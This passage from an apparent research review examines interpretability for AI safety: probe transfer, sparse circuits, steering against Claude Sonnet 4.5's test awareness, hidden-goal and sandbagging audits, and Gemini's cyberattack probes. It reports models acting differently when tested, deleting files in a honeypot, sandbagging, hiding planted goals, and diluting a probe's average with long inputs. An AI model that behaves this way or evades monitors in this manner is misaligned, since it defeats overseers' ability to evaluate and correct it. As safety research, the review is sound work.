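A trained tool is most likely to keep working when the new model is a modified copy of the old one. For example, the base-model dictionary of name features also worked on the chatbot. Transfer to a successor trained from scratch is much harder. To test whether a probe transfers in that case, researchers would have to train it on one model, apply it unchanged to the next and compare its accuracy on both. None of these studies includes that experiment, so they don't show that a probe used to monitor one model will work on its successor.

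A developer would probably retrain the probe for the new model, so the labelled examples matter as much as the probe itself. Examples of harmful requests are easy to reuse, since a request for help with a weapon is harmful whichever model receives it. Examples for a lie detector may need new labels, because a false answer that was an honest mistake from the old model would be a lie from a new model that can answer correctly. Steering vectors are also specific to each model, but the technique can be reused, as Anthropic has done with steering against test awareness on successive Claude models.

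### Gao's argument for deeper understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks rapid change in AI is a reason to aim for more understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion, he assumes that future systems with general intelligence will look very different from today's models, so safety researchers need knowledge that will still apply to those systems. He argues that the better people understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working, "or at least warn you before it fails".

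Gao compares the alternative to fixing a program by changing settings that sound relevant until the fault disappears. The programmer doesn't know which change mattered, so the next update may bring the fault back without warning. He says many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and their users hope they last long enough.

This is a good argument for finding out why a method works, but doing so may require much less than understanding a whole network. Suppose a probe detects deception because the deceptive examples were longer than the honest ones. A researcher who discovers this knows that the probe will fail on short lies, in this model and the next, without explaining anything else about either model. The argument supports complete understanding only if partial explanations often miss whatever would make a method fail.

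Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards the larger goal. For example, they could replace a model's activations with values predicted from people's explanations and check whether the model still performs well. He acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. His main evidence of progress comes from models that his team trained to be easier to understand.

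### Training models to have simple circuits

In an ordinary language model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to almost everything around it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which most weights are exactly zero. They started with a dense network and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

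The models learnt from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every unit *i* a switch *m* and trained the switches to keep the circuit small without making the answers much worse:

$$x_i' = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

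A unit works normally unless its switch is off, in which case it always outputs *x̄*, its average activation over the training text, and so carries no information about the particular input. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the units in a circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

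The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type. Working out a circuit like this took about a day. For comparison, Gao notes that a 2022 circuit for choosing between two names contained more than two dozen whole attention heads.

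A second circuit provides better evidence for his argument about transfer. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that this method should fail on a long nested list, because the extra tokens would dilute the average. The model did fail, and so did dense models of similar ability, so the explanation of one model had correctly predicted an error in others. But the dense models may not contain the same circuit, since a model could fail on long lists for other reasons.

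Even so, these results are weak evidence about the models that companies sell. Gao and colleagues built a preference for simple circuits into the training, so finding simple circuits afterwards doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. The tasks are tiny, and they couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

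They have two ideas for closing the gap. The first is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for circuits that recur at every size. They think it plausible that dense models contain the same circuits, but their evidence is preliminary. The second is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other type. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. A bridged model that covers only a narrow subject, such as deception, might be useful even if nobody can fully explain a frontier model.

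### Is full understanding possible?

One commenter on Gao's post argues that ambitious interpretability is "an unattainable goal" if it means that one person can answer any question about an AI system. The commenter's reason is that AI systems learn more of the world's detail than any human mind can hold.

Even with plenty of time for each question, the person couldn't be certain of an answer about one mechanism without showing that nothing elsewhere in the network could override it. That again means accounting for the whole network. A supporter could settle for answers that are more reliable than those from simpler methods, but even this is hard because parts of a network can compensate for damage or work against one another. The commenter also wonders why anyone would still call such a modest goal ambitious.

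The objection is a stronger argument against certainty than against useful knowledge. Nobody can keep all of a large computer program in mind either, yet engineers reliably predict what many parts of it will do, partly because people designed programs in separate parts with limited connections. It is unclear whether trained networks divide up so neatly, and Gao and colleagues themselves say that capable models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". A mathematician commenting on the post suggests that researchers might explain a model's behaviour on each kind of input without finding one explanation that covers them all.

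The first commenter still wants people to pursue most of the projects Gao describes, and thinks many of them are more likely than other approaches to apply to very different future systems. The commenter and Gao therefore disagree mainly about how to describe the goal.

### Do methods outlast findings?

Google DeepMind's team expects that most specific findings about today's models will not hold in later ones. It thinks studying current models is useful mainly for learning which methods work. A laboratory that agrees would treat these studies largely as practice for examining future models.

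The evidence supports half of this view. Facts about particular components change easily, as the name-copying head shows, and many features don't reappear even in a second dictionary trained on the same model. But the three-step method for choosing a name persisted through training and appeared in models of very different sizes. If researchers had recorded only which technique found the circuit, they would have lost a finding that still held in the next model.

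It is also harder to show that a method works in a new model than to apply it there. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on a new model, but the controls with random weights show that it may produce well-labelled features even when the model has learnt nothing. They need to test the method on cases in the new model where they already know the answer, for example by planting a hidden goal and checking whether the method finds it. Without such a test, they only have evidence that the method works in the old model.

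### Why did training produce this mechanism?

In *Position*, a paper on the science of AI, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) want researchers to study how training shapes a model instead of only examining the result. Co-author Naomi Saphra has argued since 2023 for treating a model as a snapshot of a process that changes over time. On this view, explaining why a finished model gave a certain answer leaves out why the model developed that way of answering. That explanation may apply only to one set of weights, while an explanation of training can apply to every model the same process produces.

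One example is neurons in image networks that respond to only one kind of object. Studying them once seemed a promising way to understand a network, but researchers then found that these neurons can worsen its performance. Later work traced them to an early stage of training and suggested that they are left over from it. Someone who studied only finished networks could have catalogued thousands of these neurons without discovering their link to early training.

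Knowing how a mechanism develops during training can help predict whether a new model will rely on it. Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the same text, form suddenly, early in training, as the model gets better at learning from examples in its prompt. Later studies found that this ability can fade with further training, and that models rely less on induction heads once they have memorised a task. If so, a successor trained far more on a task may depend on these heads much less, even if it still has them.

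Watching a mechanism form shows only that it appears alongside an ability. To test whether the mechanism contributes to the ability, researchers can change the training. Angelica Chen and colleagues noticed that a language model suddenly developed an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before its grammar improved. They then changed when the representation developed and confirmed that it helped improve the model's grammar. Other researchers trained hundreds of small models and checked whether those with different attention patterns also handled unfamiliar inputs differently.

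The Pythia results also suggest how such an explanation could predict whether a finding transfers. The heads that copy names appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of very different sizes. Tigges and colleagues point out that all the models were trained on the same data, and that models may first learn the skills they need most often. If that is the reason, the circuit should appear after a similar number of tokens in a larger model trained on similar text, but perhaps earlier or later in one trained on a different mixture. Repeated observation alone would give no reason to expect training data to matter more than model size.

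If researchers have found a mechanism in many different models, they have reason to expect it in the next similar one, even if they don't know why training produced it. Knowing the cause becomes more important when the next model differs in some new way, because it lets researchers work out which differences matter.

It takes more resources to study causes, though, because researchers need saved checkpoints or the means to train many models. Few model families offer checkpoints at as many sizes as Pythia. Biderman and colleagues accept that developers often need quick fixes before anyone has a theory, and they want research on training to supplement those fixes. They also warn that high-level mechanisms sometimes vary between training runs, so even a good theory may predict only a range of outcomes.

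Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more confident that a mathematical theory of training is emerging. They compare this theory to physics and interpretability to biology. But the theory they describe mostly predicts broad statistics, and they say it shouldn't try to describe everything. It might predict how quickly a model's errors will fall during training, which developers can already estimate fairly well, but not whether the model will learn to recognise a safety test.

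## Which strategy has informed real safety decisions?

Interpretability research informs a safety decision only if somebody would have acted differently without it. A finding doesn't count if the developer reports it alongside a decision that other evidence had already settled.

Outsiders can't easily tell which findings changed a developer's decision. Developers describe their tests in a system card, a document published with a new model, but readers can't see what the developer would have decided without a particular result. It helps to ask whether the decisive evidence came from the model's internals, its written reasoning or its behaviour. If the model's text had already revealed a problem, evidence from its internals probably wasn't decisive.

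### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the best-documented case, which the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. One test used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, while the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%.

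The perfect score was suspicious because Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked in over 80% of its answers that the situation looked like a test. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, also found that 58% of the model's answers in its tests referred unambiguously to being evaluated, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained why the model so rarely deceived anyone.

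A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers can't rule out test awareness just by discarding answers that mention a test. Anthropic's team therefore examined the model's internals to find out whether unspoken awareness affected its behaviour, and how it would behave without that awareness.

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early snapshot of the model with the final version. On tests of misbehaviour, the features that had grown most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. For the honeypots, the team measured features only on the prompts, so the increase couldn't have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

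The team then collected 14 vectors that might represent test awareness. Ten were autoencoder features, including these four. The remaining four vectors came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token, choosing strengths that maximized the effect without making the answers incoherent.

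All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave. Most produced misbehaviour in 0–5% of the scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%. In one scenario, the model played a company's AI assistant that had been sharing confidential techniques with students. It could delete the files without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused, but with one of the vectors subtracted, it finished its routine work and deleted them. The refusal hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had influenced the model. But the steering might also have weakened its reasoning.

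Google DeepMind describes the experiment as revealing that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved at a rate of roughly 8%. That figure is the highest of 14 results, so it isn't an estimate of how often an unsuspecting model would misbehave. It is also imprecise. Eight bad answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so the experiment can't establish whether the steered model behaves better or worse than Claude Sonnet 4. The effect also varied between tests:

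| Test | Unsteered answers that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had sabotaged research in over 40% of cases. Most of the improvement on that test remained after the team removed as much of the newer model's awareness as they could.

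### Does the vector carry more than test awareness?

Any sufficiently strong change to a model's activations might disrupt its behaviour, so the team also steered with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the selected ones. The random features reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misbehaviour.

Ten features is a small sample, however. If a quarter of all features could cause misbehaviour, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The team also didn't match the random features in strength to the vectors made from prompt pairs, and Google DeepMind reports that the best results came from one of those vectors.

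A more serious possibility is that a vector combines a direction for "this is a test" with a direction for something else, such as "behave ethically". Subtracting that vector would make the model less ethical even when it didn't suspect a test, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the change to lost test awareness. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the chosen features don't seem to represent ethics. Google DeepMind also doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

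If the vectors simply made the model less ethical, they should probably have increased financial crime too, but the system card reports that they didn't. The model may have been too firmly against financial crime for steering to make a difference, though.

Anthropic also changed the tests without changing the model. In its automated audits, one AI system invents scenarios for another. Anthropic added a filter that rejected details likely to reveal a test. Signs of test awareness fell by about 25% and misbehaviour rose by about 5%. A vector can't have caused that increase, because the filter doesn't add one to the model's activations. The more realistic scenarios may have increased misbehaviour for other reasons, but the result supports the idea that test awareness suppresses some of it.

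Finally, the team looked for the same link in an unsteered model. They collected 1,000 honeypot answers from an earlier snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of the four features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance, so the features explain little of why the model behaves well in one run and badly in another.

A stronger check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training model organisms to act differently during evaluations. Researchers can then see whether subtracting a vector restores the behaviour they trained for real use or produces new misbehaviour.

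### What the evidence changed

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and called it very likely one of the most trustworthy models yet. It trusted the safety tests mainly for behavioural reasons, even though the model suspected it was being tested in some of them. The model had behaved much the same in tests and in early use inside and outside the company, and many of the less contrived tests hadn't made it suspicious. Writing from outside the company, Zvi makes a similar argument in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, pointing out that the model also improved in situations it could easily meet in real use, where it couldn't have known it was being tested.

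The internal evidence was somewhat reassuring. Even under the most effective steering, the final model did no worse than its predecessors on Anthropic's measures. Features for mystical, often harmful AI characters had become less active during training, which suggests some of the improvement was real. The comparison of snapshots also found no growth in features for deception or secrecy, although the team admits its search could have missed such features.

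The audit therefore changed how Anthropic interpreted an evaluation. A score of 0% would have suggested that the model never misbehaves in such situations, but steering showed that this was probably too optimistic. Anthropic also concluded that it urgently needed more realistic tests, but the model's written remarks would have led to the same conclusion. Nothing in the system card indicates that the internal evidence changed the decision to release the model.

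Google DeepMind makes the stronger claim that Anthropic had lost its ability to evaluate the model and that interpretability researchers restored it. It also says the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suspects that recognising a test may simply remind it of its ethical principles. It is also unclear whether the model had become better at recognising tests, since it did about as well as earlier models when the UK's AI Security Institute asked it directly to tell tests from real use.

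### A targeted success that began with curiosity

Google DeepMind uses this case as its leading example of targeted work. It describes the goal as stopping future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task as suppressing test awareness in a current model. But Jack Lindsey says the work began out of open-ended curiosity. According to Anthropic's system card, test awareness became the audit's main focus because the model mentioned tests more often as training went on, and because the broad comparison of features showed its internal representations of tests growing stronger.

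These accounts are compatible, but together they weaken the argument for setting a target in advance. The team worked on a safety problem in a model that was about to be released, as Google DeepMind recommends. Within that problem they searched broadly, noticed a pattern, formed a hypothesis and tested it by steering. Their work supports choosing a subject because it matters for safety, but it doesn't show that researchers should also decide beforehand what they expect to find or which score they want to improve.

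It is also weak support for cataloguing a whole model. The team compared features on eight sets of text, most of which were safety tests, and didn't try to describe everything the model represents. The vectors from prompt pairs didn't require an autoencoder. The autoencoder mainly provided independent evidence of a problem the model already mentioned in most of its honeypot answers, so the team would probably have investigated test awareness without the autoencoder.

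### Test awareness in later Claude models

Anthropic changed what it published for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withholding the full results of tests in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. In the company's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it was also aware of this when it didn't mention it. The company therefore didn't trust the results to show how the model would act in a real emergency. This was a definite change to a safety evaluation, and the decisive evidence was the model's written output. The earlier steering experiments may have made Anthropic more likely to suspect unspoken awareness, but the company doesn't cite them as the reason.

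Anthropic has since repeated the steering. A later Anthropic system card has a section on suppressing test awareness and another on an internal follow-up to cases where the model left out concerning information. In those cases, the team started from suspicious answers and then monitored features to learn more about them.

In 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations also seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. If the company measured those effects by steering, the estimate is accurate only if the steering vectors represent test awareness and little else. Anthropic says the trend is worth watching closely, so the internal evidence has helped it decide what to monitor.

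### Finding a hidden goal

Tests with known answers can show whether auditors would find a problem that a model doesn't mention. For the game they ran in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal the goal of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model is scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the goal.

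Google DeepMind counts the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders, but the auditors also used a text search to look for suspicious training documents. If a model developed a harmful goal by accident, its training data might contain no document describing that goal. Google DeepMind considers it highly unclear whether the same methods would work in that case.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. A single agent succeeded in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents at once and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

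Combining findings is difficult because somebody has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would find the goal in

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 75\%$$

of attempts. But an auditor facing ten different reports wouldn't know which to believe.

Removing tools from the agents showed that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. The team had developed the agents on the same game, so the success rates may be too high. Anthropic has also used agents on real models. In its audit of Claude 4, one agent held hundreds of conversations at once and examined only what the model wrote. It found several behaviours described in the system card, including a tendency for two copies of the model to drift into expressions of spiritual bliss when they talk to each other.

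### Internal and external tools on 56 models

One model with one goal is a poor basis for comparing tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then used one of two methods to teach the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

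| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| A helper that makes the model continue many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the model write many varied user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

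The five tools that used the model's internals helped most on the easiest models, which had learnt from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's performance because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

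The comparison is somewhat unfair to internal tools. The outside techniques helped only when another language model generated many varied prompts for them. Three of the five internal tools read activations on the same 50 general prompts, which may reveal little about a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and no internal tool helped the agent discover this. When a helper made these models write user messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confessing.

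The agent found some things with internal tools that it missed with chat. On one model that was subtly sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. When it had a helper, it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two outside techniques.

Sometimes the agent had good evidence and didn't use it. One model cheated at programming by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The autoencoder revealed features for the input and output of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about code. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have understood the clue, so the low scores partly reflect the agent's limits.

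The results from this benchmark and the hidden-goal game aren't really comparable, though they seem to conflict about internal tools. In the game, agents could also search training data, and the designers had trained the goal into the model with documents. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained this way were easier to audit. They also warn that narrow extra training may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops during ordinary training.

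Another game was about detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to the models' behaviour alone wasn't enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that probes and sparse autoencoders later showed promise. But the researchers tried these methods only after learning which of the ten models were sandbagging, and they acknowledge that the results aren't strong evidence that the methods would have won the game.

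### Probes as monitors in Gemini

The clearest practical use of internal evidence is detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which is less ambitious than discovering a hidden goal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed Google's use of probes for this purpose in the public version of Gemini. Detecting these requests is difficult because they closely resemble legitimate questions about computer security.

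A probe adds very little to the cost of running the service because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed. Having a second language model read every request might double that cost. The team's best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Simple probes failed on long inputs. A standard probe scores each token's activation *x* and averages the scores over all *n* tokens. The team's alternative first passes each activation through a small network, giving *y*, and then keeps only the highest score from each of several scoring directions *v*:

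$$f_{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j, \qquad f_{max} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_{j}\, (v_k \cdot y_j)$$

Suppose each token in a harmful 50-token passage scores 10, and everything else scores zero. The average score is 5 in a 100-token prompt but only 0.05 in a 10,000-token prompt, so an attacker could hide the request in a long document. The maximum score is 10 in both cases. Using the maximum let the team train probes on short prompts and use them on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

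The team also combined the two kinds of monitor. The combined system uses the probe alone when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the other prompts to a language model. With the language model checking about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide.

Kramár and colleagues report that their probing techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remain difficult.

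Here, internal evidence affects a decision whenever the probe alone classifies a prompt as harmful or harmless. Google could have used a language model instead, so using the internals mainly reduced the compute needed for monitoring. The researchers chose a target harm from the start, labelled examples of it and compared classifiers. They didn't need to know how Gemini represents a cyberattack or have a catalogue of its features.

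### The cases by strategy

| Case | How the work began | Decisive evidence | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's cyberattack monitors | With a known harm and labelled examples | Internals, often backed up by a language model | A safeguard in public use |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's honeypot score | With an open question about a safety problem, followed by a test | Written remarks raised the concern, and steering estimated its effect | How Anthropic read an evaluation |
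| Claude Haiku 4.5's extreme scenarios | With ordinary behavioural tests | Written remarks | Which results Anthropic published |
| Claude Opus 4.6 answering in Russian | With odd answers, then open-ended descriptions of activations | Internals suggested the cause, and the training data confirmed it | The diagnosis of a training fault |

Only the first two cases clearly show evidence from a model's internals changing a safety decision. The Russian answers are the best example of undirected description being useful in practice, but the fault was already visible in the model's behaviour and wasn't mainly a safety problem. Internal evidence did not stop a release in any of these cases.

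Two cases from two companies are too few to show which strategy works better. Nobody has counted how many projects of each kind failed to influence a decision, and companies may use internal evidence in ways they don't publish. Both cases also involved safety problems that were easy to notice, since Google already knew that people misuse models for cyberattacks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was openly commenting on its tests. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss. The hidden-goal and sandbagging games come closer to testing this, but they used models in which researchers had planted the problems.
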